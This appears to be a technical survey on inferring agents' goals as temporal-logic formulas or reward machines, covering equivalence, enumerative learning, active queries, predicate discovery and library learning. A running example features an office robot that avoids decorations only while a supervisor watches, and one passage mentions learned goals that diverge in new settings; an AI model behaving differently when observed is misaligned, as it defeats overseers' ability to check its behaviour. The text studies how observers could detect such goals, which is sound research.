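If the robot's map is a corridor with the coffee machine between the starting square and the office, every trip that reaches the office passes the machine first. F(c ∧ F o), F c ∧ F o and F o therefore have the same value on every trip the robot can make. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) reports a real case in Taxi, a standard test environment. There, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" have the same value on every possible trip, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up.

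Goals that agree on every possible trip lead to the same optimal behaviour, but so can some goals that disagree. Shehab and colleagues define policy equivalence for agents that value some randomness in their actions as well as reward. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent on a map if the optimal agent for each has the same action probabilities in every state after every possible sequence of labels. Making the same trip is not enough. An efficient office robot that starts beside the coffee machine makes the same trip for "machine, then office" as for "both in any order". But if something had sent it to the office first, it would have to return there after getting coffee under the ordered goal and not under the other, so the two goals are not policy-equivalent.

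Policy equivalence still misses differences that matter. In the block-stacking task with a forbidden arrangement, the smallest machine that explains the robot's behaviour uses the same node for success and failure. Yet success earns the robot 1 point at every later step, while the forbidden arrangement earns it 0.2 points once and then nothing.

### Changes to a reward that never matter

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that for any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, there is some environment in which the best policy for the new reward is not optimal for the old one.

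Adding a bonus for progress is a common way to change the goal by accident. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a well-known case in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving towards a destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. An office robot with the same kind of bonus could step towards the coffee machine and back again indefinitely. If the bonus came from a potential, the robot would lose as much reward by stepping away as it had gained by stepping towards the machine, after allowing for discounting.

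Even adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is potential shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. But the definition Skalse and colleagues use requires Φ to be zero in any state where the trip ends. If entering the office with coffee earns 1 and ends the trip, a robot that gets an extra point per step does better by staying out of the office for ever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

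On a single map, many more changes to the reward leave the best actions the same. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer can assign any value Ψ(s) to each state and choose any reward for which the best actions attain exactly that value and all other actions fall short. The other actions can fall short by any amount, so a reward that makes a wrong turn slightly bad is equivalent to one that makes it disastrous. A Boltzmann agent reveals more about its reward, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the observer knows β, even doubling the reward produces a detectable change in the agent's behaviour.

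### How duplicates distort the prior

A grammar generates expressions, but an observer wants probabilities for goals. The office grammar generates 606 expressions of up to four nodes. Five of them state that the robot never steps on a decoration:

G ¬d, ¬F d, G G ¬d, ¬F F d, G ¬F d

If the observer treats the 606 expressions as equally probable, this goal gets five times the probability of a goal with one spelling. The table also shows the total under the length prior, which gives each expression of size n a probability of 10⁻ⁿ.

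| Goal | Spellings up to size 4 | Share of a uniform prior | Total under the length prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the office | 18 | 3.0% | 0.0126 |
| Never step on a decoration | 5 | 0.8% | 0.0023 |
| Be at the machine on the fourth step | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0001 |

Under the length prior, the shortest spelling of "reach the office" is ten times as probable as the shortest spelling of "no decorations". Counting all the spellings reduces the ratio to 5.5. Neither ratio reflects anything about robots, and both would change if the author added an operator to the grammar. Adding up the spellings gives the right prior only for an observer who believes that goals arise by assembling symbols at random. Duplicates also waste computation, since an observer who uses inverse planning would run the planner 18 times for the single goal of reaching the office.

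### Rewrite rules and automata

The remedy that takes the least computation is to avoid generating the duplicates. Roy and Huang's program never builds F F φ or G G φ. It also skips F φ ∨ F ψ, because F(φ ∨ ψ) is shorter and means the same, and it has similar rules for G and X. It allows "not" only directly in front of an atom and rejects two-part formulas whose halves are identical. Of the five formulas for "no decorations", it generates only G ¬d. But the rules still allow some duplicates, such as c U F o, which mentions coffee but is equivalent to F o, because F o is already true at the start of any trace that reaches the office.

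Automata give a complete test of whether two LTLf formulas state the same goal. Every formula has a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it, and the smallest such automaton is unique apart from the names of its nodes. An observer can therefore build the smallest automaton for each formula, number the nodes in a fixed order and compare the transition tables. F o and c U F o both give an automaton with two nodes, "not yet" and "done". F(c ∧ F o) needs three nodes and F c ∧ F o needs four, so the test distinguishes them. In the worst case, however, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

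Numbering the nodes in a fixed order also merges reward machines that differ only in their node names. For example, Shehab and colleagues' solver returned six such versions of one machine for the task of patrolling four rooms.

### Keeping one expression per class

The remedy that saves most work is to merge every pair of formulas that behave alike on the data. Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024) use it in *LTL learning on GPUs*, which describes a program that searches for a formula separating good traces from bad ones. The search works upwards from the atoms:

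1. Build every formula of the next size by applying an operator to smaller formulas already in store.
2. Compute the new formula's value at every step of every trace, and write the values as strings of bits.
3. If a stored formula has exactly the same bits, discard the new one.
4. Stop if the first bit is 1 for every good trace and 0 for every bad trace.

Storing each formula's truth values as bits makes them fast to compute. On the robot's original trip, c is 01000, and shifting the string one place to the left gives 10000, which is X c. The other operators also take only a few such steps. When two formulas have the same bits, one can safely be discarded, because the bits of a compound formula depend only on the bits of its parts. Replacing the discarded formula with the kept one inside any larger formula therefore leaves the larger formula's bits unchanged.

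The comparison has to cover all the bits. On the original trip, c and o are both false at the first step, but X c is true there and X o is false. A program that merged c and o because their first bits matched would lose one of those formulas.

Valizadeh and colleagues' program was on average at least 46 times as fast as earlier learners, and the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) describes the approach as perhaps the most scalable. But the number of formulas still grows exponentially with their size, and longer recordings have more bits, so fewer formulas match. In practice the search can't go much beyond formulas of size 8.

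*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) extends the search with a tool called BOLT, which lists formulas up to size 8 in the same way and then combines them using only "and" and "or". BOLT treats each formula as the set of traces that satisfy it, and looks for a combination of unions and intersections of these sets that contains every good trace and no bad one. This is the Boolean set cover problem. It is quick to check whether a solution exists, because one exists exactly when, for every pair of one good and one bad trace, some stored formula is true of the good one and false of the bad one.

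From this point only the first bit for each trace matters, because later operators don't use the other steps. Many formulas differ only in the other bits, so they become identical. Bathie and colleagues measured this on 780 tasks and found that it reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.54 on average, ranging from 1.09 to 48.22, on top of the merging during the search. BOLT then removes most formulas for which another formula is no longer and correctly classifies at least the same traces. This shrinks the list by a further factor of 3.5 to 6.6, depending on how thoroughly it checks. It searches the remaining combinations by keeping only the 100 most accurate of each size. If that fails, it splits the traces into smaller groups, solves each group and joins the answers.

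The researchers tested BOLT on 15,595 tasks with traces of 16 to 64 steps. It solved 14,374 of them within a minute, against 11,468 for Scarlet, the best earlier tool that runs on an ordinary processor. BOLT was more than 100 times as fast on over 70 per cent of the tasks, and its formula was at least as short in 98 per cent. It solved all 2,160 tasks with ordered sequences of conditions, where Scarlet solved 1,188, but on the 1,800 tasks that required several events in any order, it solved 1,082 and Scarlet solved 1,304. The program that runs on graphics processors could handle 11,038 of the tasks. It solved 10,948 of those, and BOLT solved 10,259.

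BOLT is not guaranteed to find the smallest formula. Like satisfiability-based learning, it returns only one formula, even though several formulas with different meanings can tie for the smallest, as Neider and Gavran point out.

### Finding a trace that separates two goals

Roy and Huang's program keeps every formula that fits the data, and asks a person about the differences. The set of formulas that still fit is called the version space. The procedure is as follows:

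1. A person labels a few traces as acceptable or not.
2. The program lists all formulas up to a size limit, keeps those that agree with the labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the version space and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree.
4. If no such trace exists, the two state the same goal, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
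5. Otherwise, the person labels that trace. Whichever label they give, at least one of the two formulas is wrong, and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until no distinguishable rivals remain.

The search in step 3 extends a trace one step at a time and computes what each formula still requires of the remaining steps. For example, if the robot starts in the office, the ordered goal F(c ∧ F o) still requires everything, while the unordered goal F c ∧ F o now requires only F c. If the robot then goes to the machine, the unordered goal is complete, but the ordered one still requires a visit to the office. The trace {o}, {c} therefore separates the two goals. Because the search tries shorter traces first, it returns one of the shortest traces that separate them.

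The researchers tested this on 36 target formulas with a simulated person who always answered correctly. Every run began with ten labelled traces. In 20 tasks the program could ask about any sequence of labels, and in the other 16 it could ask only about trips possible on a given map, including the 108-square office map.

| Traces the program could ask about | Runs that found the goal | Extra labels needed, average | Equivalent rivals dropped per run |
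|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence | 100 of 100 | 6.2 | 12 to 20 |
| Only possible trips | 80 of 80 | 2.5 | about 300 |

The searches for the largest targets generated up to 5.1 million formulas, yet a person would have had to label only about 21 traces in total. Restricting the questions to trips possible on the map made more goals equivalent, so the program needed fewer labels. However, the goal it found could then differ from the intended one in ways that never show on that map.

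Duplicates also caused failures in the experiments. Another version of the program compared its hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of them led to a question. When it chose the three that behaved most like the hypothesis, it found the goal in only 64 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces, because rewordings of the hypothesis kept filling the shortlist and leaving out real rivals. On the office map, when it chose the smallest rivals first, it succeeded in 5 of 35 runs. Many of the formulas there were impossible to satisfy, such as those that require the robot to start on a marked square, so they were all equivalent to "false".

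The simulated person could also give hints, such as that something required was missing. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16 per cent, but when the program used incorrect hints to exclude formulas, it found the goal in only 54 to 74 per cent of runs. In one failed run, the target was G F a and the program returned F G a, which differs from it only on a recording with no steps.

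The size limit is the method's main constraint. Roy and Huang set it to one more than the size of the true formula, a size that a real observer wouldn't know. They count a negated atom as one node, so the office robot's full goal has size 8 by their measure, larger than any of their targets, which went up to size 7. A search up to size 9 generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

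Even so, no finite set of labelled recordings is enough to single out certain goals. An example adapted from ten Cate and colleagues compares F(c ∧ o), "reach a coffee machine that is in the office", with the chain F(c ∧ F(o ∧ F(c ∧ F(o ∧ …)))). If c and o are ever true at the same step, that step satisfies every level of the chain. If they never are, each level needs a later step than the one before. A chain with more levels than the longest recording has steps therefore agrees with F(c ∧ o) on every recording, and if longer recordings are added, a longer chain will agree on those too. Labelling patterns instead of single recordings avoids the problem for some formulas. A person could accept "any number of empty steps, then the office", which rules out "reach the office within n steps" for every n. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that a finite set of such patterns always singles out one meaning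 for formulas built from "and", "or" and a version of "eventually" that excludes the present step.

### Goals that merging hides

Merging formulas by observational equivalence can delete the agent's actual goal, which matters to an observer who wants to predict what the agent will do next, though not to one who needs only a formula that fits. A single five-step trip gives each formula a string of five bits, one for each step, so only 32 strings are possible. An enumerator that kept one formula per string would keep at most 32 of the 2.3 million office expressions shorter than the robot's intended goal. The intended goal has the string 11000 on that trip, as does F c, which has only two nodes. The program would keep F c, "visit the machine", and discard the intended goal, with its conditions on the office, the order and the decorations.

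Merging the two goals would also discard evidence. A robot that wanted only to visit the machine would have had no reason to walk on to the office, so an observer using inverse planning can distinguish F c from F(c ∧ F o) even on a trip that gives them identical bits. An observer who plans to score goals by the agent's actions should therefore merge only goals that imply the same action probabilities.

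More data of the usual kind may not reveal the mistake. Roy and Huang tested the hypotheses from the runs that compared only three rivals, using trips where an agent chose its actions at random. Sixty tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses with arbitrary traces but only 3 of 135 on the maps, where 300 tests exposed 21. The hypotheses that survived disagreed with the true goal on at most 0.2 per cent of random trips, but an agent pursuing the wrong goal might seek out exactly those trips. Researchers have trained agents whose learned goal matched the intended one throughout training but diverged from it in a new setting.

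Policy equivalence carries the same risk when the environment changes. Suppose a faulty lift takes the office robot to the office or the mail room with equal probability. One reward gives 10 for arriving at the office by lift and 0 for the mail room, and another gives 0 for the office and 10 for the mail room. Both average 5, so they lead to the same behaviour. After an engineer repairs the lift so that it always goes to the office, taking it earns 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward and any change of environment, some other reward is equivalent in the old environment but has whatever average payoffs we choose in the new one, for every action whose results have changed.

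The proof relies on rewards that can differ depending on where a step leads. A goal grammar limits that freedom, because any arrival in the office satisfies F o, whether the robot took the lift or the stairs. The problem remains, though. In the corridor example, F o and F(c ∧ F o) are the same goal until someone opens a second door to the office.

An observer can guard against this by merging only logically equivalent formulas at the start and keeping all members of every other class. If the observer has a model of the new environment, they can then use Roy and Huang's search to look for a possible trip there that separates two surviving goals. For the corridor with a second door, the search would find the walk that goes straight in.

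## Where the basic predicates come from

An observer can tell apart two goals that both fit the behavior seen so far only by finding a trace on which they disagree. Sometimes no such trace exists, because the goals differ only in something the basic predicates don't describe.

If two trips have the same trace, every expression in the grammar gives them the same value. An atom's value at a step depends only on the label at that step, so it is the same on both trips. The value of a larger expression depends only on the values of its parts at the various steps, so it is the same too. Enlarging the grammar without adding atoms, or naming a combination of existing atoms, therefore can't distinguish the trips. Reward machines have the same limit, because a machine given the same trace twice passes through the same nodes and gives the same rewards.

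Suppose the office robot's rule is to avoid decorations only while a supervisor is watching. On two trips, it takes the same path and crosses a decoration between the coffee machine and the office. The supervisor is watching on the first trip, so the robot breaks its rule, and is at lunch on the second, so the robot keeps it. Both trips have the trace {}, {c}, {d}, {o}, so every expression built from c, o and d has the same value on both, and none of them expresses the robot's goal. With one more atom, w for "the supervisor is watching", the goal can be written as F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬(w ∧ d), which has size 11, two more than the goal without the supervisor condition.

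If the state includes the supervisor but the labelling function ignores them, a better labelling function solves the problem. If the state is only the robot's square, no labelling function can recover information about the supervisor. Goals written as code have the same limit, even when they read the state directly.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* explicitly requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Researchers who set the task can choose atoms that meet this condition, but an observer trying to work out the task can't be sure that the atoms they choose do.

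### Few atoms or one for every state

Goal grammars usually have only a handful of atoms. *FORM* (2025), a method for learning reward machines, assumes far fewer labels than states. The office grammar's three atoms allow at most eight labels for 108 squares. Goals written with these atoms are short and apply to any map with a coffee machine, an office and decorations. But the observer can't consider a goal about anything else, such as staying near the windows.

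At the other extreme, each square gets its own atom. Two different paths then never have the same trace, so the labels lose nothing that the state contains. The cost is length. If decorations stand on six squares, the atom d becomes

s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ s₃ ∨ s₄ ∨ s₅ ∨ s₆

which has size 11, and the robot's whole goal grows from size 9 to size 19. The number of expressions also grows faster. With 108 atoms it eventually multiplies by 4 + 2√(3 × 108) = 40 for each extra node, compared with 10 for three atoms.

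A grammar of this kind also generalises badly. Suppose an observer gives all 115 symbols (108 atoms and seven operators) the same probability, and has seen the robot walk around five of the six decorations. A goal that forbids only those five squares is two nodes shorter than one that forbids all six, so the length prior favours it by 115², or about 13,000 to 1. With the single atom d, avoiding five decorations is evidence about the sixth. If someone moves a vase, a goal written in terms of squares still forbids the old spot.

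### Learning the labels and the machine together

An observer would like something in between, with atoms that group the states the agent treats alike. Shehab and colleagues' 2025 method for inferring a reward machine from an agent's policy requires those groups as input. Their 2026 follow-up infers the groups as well. There, the observer knows the map and the probability of each action after each history of squares, but not the labels, the nodes or the rewards.

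The method uses the same satisfiability problem as the 2025 one, with extra variables for the labels. For every state k and label p, a variable Lₚₖ is true if state k has label p. Each state has exactly one label, which is an arbitrary symbol. If Bₚ is the table of moves for label p, the table for state k is

Mₖ = (B₁ ∧ L₁ₖ) ∨ (B₂ ∧ L₂ₖ) ∨ …

so each state moves the machine as its label does. The solver applies these tables along a history of states, where the 2025 method applied the tables for known labels.

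The office robot's original trip shows how this can reveal an atom. The robot started at square A, and the coffee machine was at square B. The robot stepped left from A at the start, and down from A after the history A, B, A. If A and B had the same label, the two histories would be one copy and three copies of that label. A two-node machine ends at the same node in both cases, whether the label leaves it where it is, moves it once for good, or flips it back and forth, so it can't produce both steps. A solver limited to two nodes must therefore give the coffee machine its own label, which serves as the atom c.

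With three nodes, one rival machine counts steps and ignores where the robot is. The 2025 paper's optional rule, that repeating a label changes nothing, excludes this machine.

The observer doesn't need longer histories when the labels are unknown. The limit on their length is still |S| × u², the number of states times the square of the node limit, because a label depends only on the state and so adds no new combinations to the earlier proof.

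#### Results on a small grid

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 16 squares, where the robot occasionally slips into a neighbouring square. In one task it repeatedly carries goods from one corner to the opposite corner while avoiding a danger zone of four squares. Given the policy for histories of up to nine steps, the solver returned 12 solutions, all of them the correct machine and labels under different names. It put the pick-up square, the drop-off square and the danger zone into separate groups, and all the other squares into a fourth. It could identify the danger zone because the policy specified how the robot would behave after every history, including those that passed through the zone.

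In the other task, patrolling four rooms in order, the solver returned 36 solutions, again all correct. They combine six ways of naming the nodes with six ways of naming the labels. The six ways of naming the labels imply that the solver was given exactly four labels, the true number. In principle an observer could do without this hint and allow 16 labels, since there are only 16 squares. But the solver could then use spare labels to split a room in two without changing the robot's behaviour, so there would be many more solutions.

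Another version avoids storing every history by querying only selected ones. It samples 100 or 200 of the candidate solutions that fit short histories. It then looks for pairs of longer histories that end in the same square and split the sample evenly, with half the candidates putting both histories at one node and half putting them at two. It queries the robot's policy after the histories in the 250 pairs that come closest to an even split. If the robot behaves differently after the two histories in a pair, every candidate that put them at one node is wrong. If it behaves the same, no candidate can be ruled out, because an agent can act alike at two different nodes.

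For the patrol task, the two versions compare as follows.

| | All histories up to 9 steps | Selected histories up to 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

With 200 sampled candidates, the selective version reached the 36 correct solutions in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials. A version that queried random pairs still had 378 candidates left on average.

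These queries require an agent whose policy the observer can consult after any history, which isn't possible when watching a person or a stranger's robot. The method also needs a finite list of states and a limit on the number of nodes, and its labels are attached to particular squares, so they don't apply to a new map. If the state is only the robot's square, the method can't find a label that depends on whether the supervisor is there. If the state also records the supervisor's presence, the list doubles to 32 states, and the solver could in principle find such a label.

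### Symbols learned from rewards

There are too many possible camera images to list each one as a state. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) trains a neural network to take an image and output a probability for each symbol. The symbols drive a reward machine whose structure the researchers supply, and training adjusts the network until the machine predicts the rewards the agent received. In a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava, agents trained this way earned nearly as much reward as agents given the true labels.

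A network can fit every reward and still get the symbols wrong. With five symbols, counting "nothing here", there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to map the true symbols onto the learned ones. If the task is to visit a and b in any order, 54 of these mappings fit all possible data, because the network can swap a and b and can confuse the three irrelevant symbols with one another in 3³ = 27 ways. If the task is to visit a, then b, and never c, which is the office robot's goal, only four mappings fit, and all four map a, b and c correctly. Across their tasks, Umili and colleagues found an average of 27 fitting mappings for goals without prohibitions and 6 for goals with them, counting the correct one.

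Swapping the symbols a and b is harmless when the goal is to visit both in any order, but it reverses the order if the observer reuses them in "a, then b". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to such errors, calls them reasoning shortcuts and says researchers have studied them relatively little in reinforcement learning.

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the machine's structure along with the symbols instead of assuming the machine is known. On eight tasks, their agents generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, which has memory but no explicit machine. Results were similar whether the machine was allowed 5 nodes or 30. Dewidar and Umili set the number of symbols to the true number, five, which they call unrealistic. They measured only the agents' rewards, so the results don't show whether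 each symbol corresponds to a real object. Both methods learn from rewards, which an observer of behaviour doesn't see.

### Sensors that sometimes err

A different line of work keeps the list of atoms and drops the assumption that the labels are right. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) gives a robot one imperfect sensor for each atom and uses Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust each reading. The 2026 successor, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, has an example in which the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time. Only two of the 108 squares have coffee machines, and the sensor can misfire on any of the others, so when it reports coffee, the probability that the robot is at a machine is only 65 per cent.

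The learner therefore works with probabilities. From each recording it draws ten possible traces, making each atom true with its estimated probability, and looks for a short machine that classifies most of the traces correctly. While acting, the agent tracks the probability that it is at each node of the machine. A simpler method counts an atom as true when its probability passes a cut-off, but the results depend heavily on the cut-off chosen. With sensors that were right 80 per cent of the time, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every reading and the agent learned nothing.

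In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required atom was faulty. Agents solved all three office tasks when that sensor was right 90 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, they still managed the two delivery tasks but did worse at visiting four places in order. Longer sequences are harder because the chance of recording a successful trip without any error falls exponentially with the number of places. At 80 per cent, agents did well with up to three places, did worse with four and mostly failed with five.

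The method also treats repeated readings as independent evidence. If the robot stands beside the coffee machine and gets the same reading three times, its confidence that it has coffee rises from 65 to 88 to 96 per cent. But if the sensor tends to misfire in that spot, the second and third readings add no new evidence.

Preferring short machines causes another error, unrelated to noise. On a map where the robot can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, the learner returns "reach the office" and leaves out the coffee.

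In most experiments the researchers simulated the sensors and set their error rates. In one test they instead trained simple classifiers on labelled recordings of 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average scores were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations, where 1 is perfect. With these classifiers, agents fell short of the best performance even when they had a hand-written machine, and agents with a learned machine did slightly worse.

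So the method still assumes that the list of atoms is complete, that each atom has a detector, and that it is known for certain whether a trip succeeded. It can allow for a sensor that often misses the supervisor, but not for a list with no atom for the supervisor.

### Sub-goals from camera images

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, start without a list. Their evidence is video of a simulated robot arm arranging blocks, and they assume that a skilled demonstrator passes through sub-goals more often than through other states. Their program works like this:

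1. Crop each frame to the table and convert it into a list of numbers with a neural network already trained on ordinary photographs.
2. Group similar frames with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Each dense group counts as a sub-goal.
3. Pick the most typical frame in each group as its prototype.
4. Define one atom per group, which is true when the current frame is close enough to the prototype.
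5. Follow the order in which the atoms become true in each demonstration, and add the corresponding transitions to a reward machine.

The prototypes are pictures, so a person can see what each atom means. The program found the correct machine for all five tasks, using from one to six demonstrations per task. Stacking three blocks in a fixed order needed one. Placing three blocks at set locations needed six, one for each possible order, because the machine contains only the orders that appear in the videos. Agents trained on the learned machines placed the blocks about as accurately as agents that knew every block's true position.

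The atoms depend on settings that the researchers tuned for each task. The distance that counts as "close enough" ranged from 1.9 to 3.0, and the minimum number of frames in a group ranged from 15 to 110. A scripted expert produced the demonstrations and covered every order, which ordinary human videos might not. The method also needs a camera with a view of the whole workspace.

Clustering can find only what the demonstrator does often. A careful office robot never steps on a decoration, so no frames would show this and no group would form. The grammar would then have no atom for d, and the observer couldn't express the prohibition. The first step also removes everything outside the table, including a supervisor standing at the door.

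### Predicates proposed by vision-language models

A vision-language model can name things that a demonstration shows only once. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, use one to invent predicates for planning. A predicate is a reusable pattern for atoms. For example, OnTop(x, y) yields one atom for each pair of objects. The robot learns from fewer than 15 short demonstrations by people, each consisting of images and the names of the actions between them. The method has four stages:

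1. The model looks at each demonstration and proposes atoms, such as "the apple is on the round table".
2. The program discards proposals that mention unknown objects, replaces the remaining objects with variables and removes duplicates.
3. For each image, the model judges whether each atom is true. An answer of "unknown" counts as false.
4. A search keeps a small set of predicates that lets a planner work efficiently, and learns how each action changes them.

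In one domain, the demonstrations showed a person wiping a table and throwing an object away. The robot then had to wipe a table in a different room and put the eraser back afterwards. The eraser was in a bin, and there was an obstacle on the table. The method had invented the predicate NoObjectsOnTop, so the planner could work out that the robot had to clear the table first. On three simulated domains, the method had higher success rates than the others tested when problems had more objects and needed longer plans than the demonstrations. It also worked on a real four-legged robot. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) is a later paper on the same theme.

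Predicates such as NoObjectsOnTop apply to tables that the robot has never seen, so they avoid the weakness of one atom per state. But the vision-language model has to detect whether they hold, so its mistakes become wrong labels. The last stage partly guards against this by dropping predicates that the model labels unreliably.

Athalye and colleagues supply the objects, the actions and the predicates that state the goals, such as "the table is wiped" and "the object is in the container". Their method invents the intermediate conditions that a planner needs. To infer goals, an observer would have to change the method's last stage so that it keeps the predicates that best explain the agent's choices instead of those that make planning efficient.

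The list of objects would also need to change. If a person stood in view of the camera, the model might well propose Watching(supervisor, robot). Unless the supervisor was already on the list, the program would delete the proposal as an error.

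## Extending the grammar by learning new building blocks

A new atom lets an observer describe something that no earlier expression could mention. Library learning leaves the atoms alone. It looks for combinations of symbols that keep recurring and gives each one a short name, much as a programmer turns a repeated piece of code into a function. An observer could apply it to goals in four steps:

1. Infer the goals of a batch of agents with the original grammar.
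2. Look for sub-expressions that recur in those goals, leaving blanks where they differ.
3. Name each one that makes the whole collection shorter, counting the cost of its definition.
4. Rewrite the goals with the new names, and search again with the larger grammar.

### When a name pays for itself

Suppose the observer has watched several office robots, and many of their goals have the form "this place, then that one". The observer can define

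P(x, y) = F(x ∧ F y)

"Machine, then office" is F(c ∧ F o) when written out, which has five nodes. Using the name P, it is P(c, o), which has three. The definition of P adds another five nodes, but only once.

| Uses of the pattern | Nodes without the name | Nodes with the name and its definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 10 | 50 | 35 |

The name pays from the third use, and n uses save 2n − 5 nodes. Chu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, use a fuller version of this sum to learn functions for drawing computer chips. They count tokens, the names, numbers and symbols in the code, and value a function at

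n(f − κ) − d − 2p

where n is the number of uses, f the tokens that the function supplies at each use, κ the tokens needed to call it, d the length of its definition and p the number of programs that import it. For P, f is 3 (two F's and one ∧), κ is 1 and d is 5, which gives 2n − 5 again, minus 2p. That last term can decide the matter. If every goal is a separate program that uses P once, the import charge cancels the saving exactly, and P never pays however many robots have such goals.

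*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing the single best function to add is NP-complete even when every program is a flat list of symbols. A function with more fixed symbols shortens a program more each time it is used, but it can be used in fewer places.

### How a name changes the search

An observer who lists expressions in order of size now meets the goals in a different order.

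| Goal | Size before | Shorter expressions before | Size with P | Shorter expressions with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, then office, decorations ignored | 5 | 606 | 3 | 15 |
| Machine, then office, no decorations | 9 | 2.3 million | 7 | 49,203 |
| Both places in any order, no decorations | 9 | 2.3 million | 9 | 3.9 million |

The intended goal comes much sooner. The unordered goal comes later, because it can't use P and P has created many new, shorter expressions that come before it.

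The prior shifts in the same way. If the observer added P as an eleventh equally likely option, each random choice would require 12/11 further expressions on average, and the building process might never finish. Giving each atom a probability of 1/9 and each operator 1/12 brings the average back to 1. "Machine, then office" then has a prior of 1/972, about a hundred times its old value. The prior of "office only" was 1,000 times as high as that of "machine, then office" and is now 9 times as high. With β = 1, the observer now needs to see two of the robot's trips, instead of four, to favor "machine, then office".

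The intended goal, which is ordered, used to have the same prior as "both places in any order, no decorations". Its prior is now 144 times as high. This helps if robots in the building tend to have ordered goals, and misleads the observer if they don't.

### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known system of this kind, which repeats three phases. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, each given by a few examples of inputs and outputs. In the "abstraction" phase, it rewrites the solutions in many equivalent forms and adds to its library the shared parts that best compress them. In the "dreaming" phase, it assembles random programs from the library, turns them into practice problems, and trains a neural network to guess which functions a problem needs. The network offsets the main drawback of adding functions to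 the library, since each one adds an option at every step of the search.

On list-processing tasks, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest element, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. Its sorting program has five function calls. The same program has 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards, with ten minutes allowed for each. Both the library and the neural network contributed to that gain, since versions with only one of them did worse than the full system.

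### Stitch and LILO

DreamCoder's abstraction phase was slow because programs have so many equivalent forms, about 10¹⁴ for one pair of small programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, a tool that skips the rewriting. Stitch builds a function from the top down, starting with a pattern that is mostly blanks, such as F(?), and filling in one blank at a time. Filling a blank can never increase the number of places that match, so the total size of the matching places limits what any completion of the pattern could save. Suppose ten inferred goals contain the pattern behind P and one contains G ¬d. P saves 15 nodes, and no pattern that begins with G can save more than the three nodes of G ¬d, so Stitch discards all patterns that begin with G without examining them.

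Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's algorithm, used about a hundredth of the memory, and found libraries of similar quality. But it matches expressions by how they are written, so it would not recognize F(F o ∧ c) as a use of P, even though swapping the two sides of an "and" doesn't change the meaning.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines Stitch with a language model. The language model writes programs from descriptions of the tasks, and an exhaustive search looks for others. Stitch then compresses the solutions into functions, and a language model gives each function a name and a short description. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved.

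| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model, unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (all parts) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

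The language model performed worse when given a library of functions with labels such as "fn_42". Adding names and descriptions recovered some of the lost performance in text editing but none in drawing, where some of the descriptions were wrong. The full system clearly outperformed a language model plus search only in drawing, where its results varied by 22 points from run to run.

A second test isolates the value of the library better. Grand and colleagues froze each finished library and ran the same exhaustive search with it, without a language model. With the original vocabulary, the search solved 22 per cent of the text-editing tasks, 29 per cent of the scene questions and 1 per cent of the drawings. With LILO's library, it solved 64, 93 and 41 per cent respectively.

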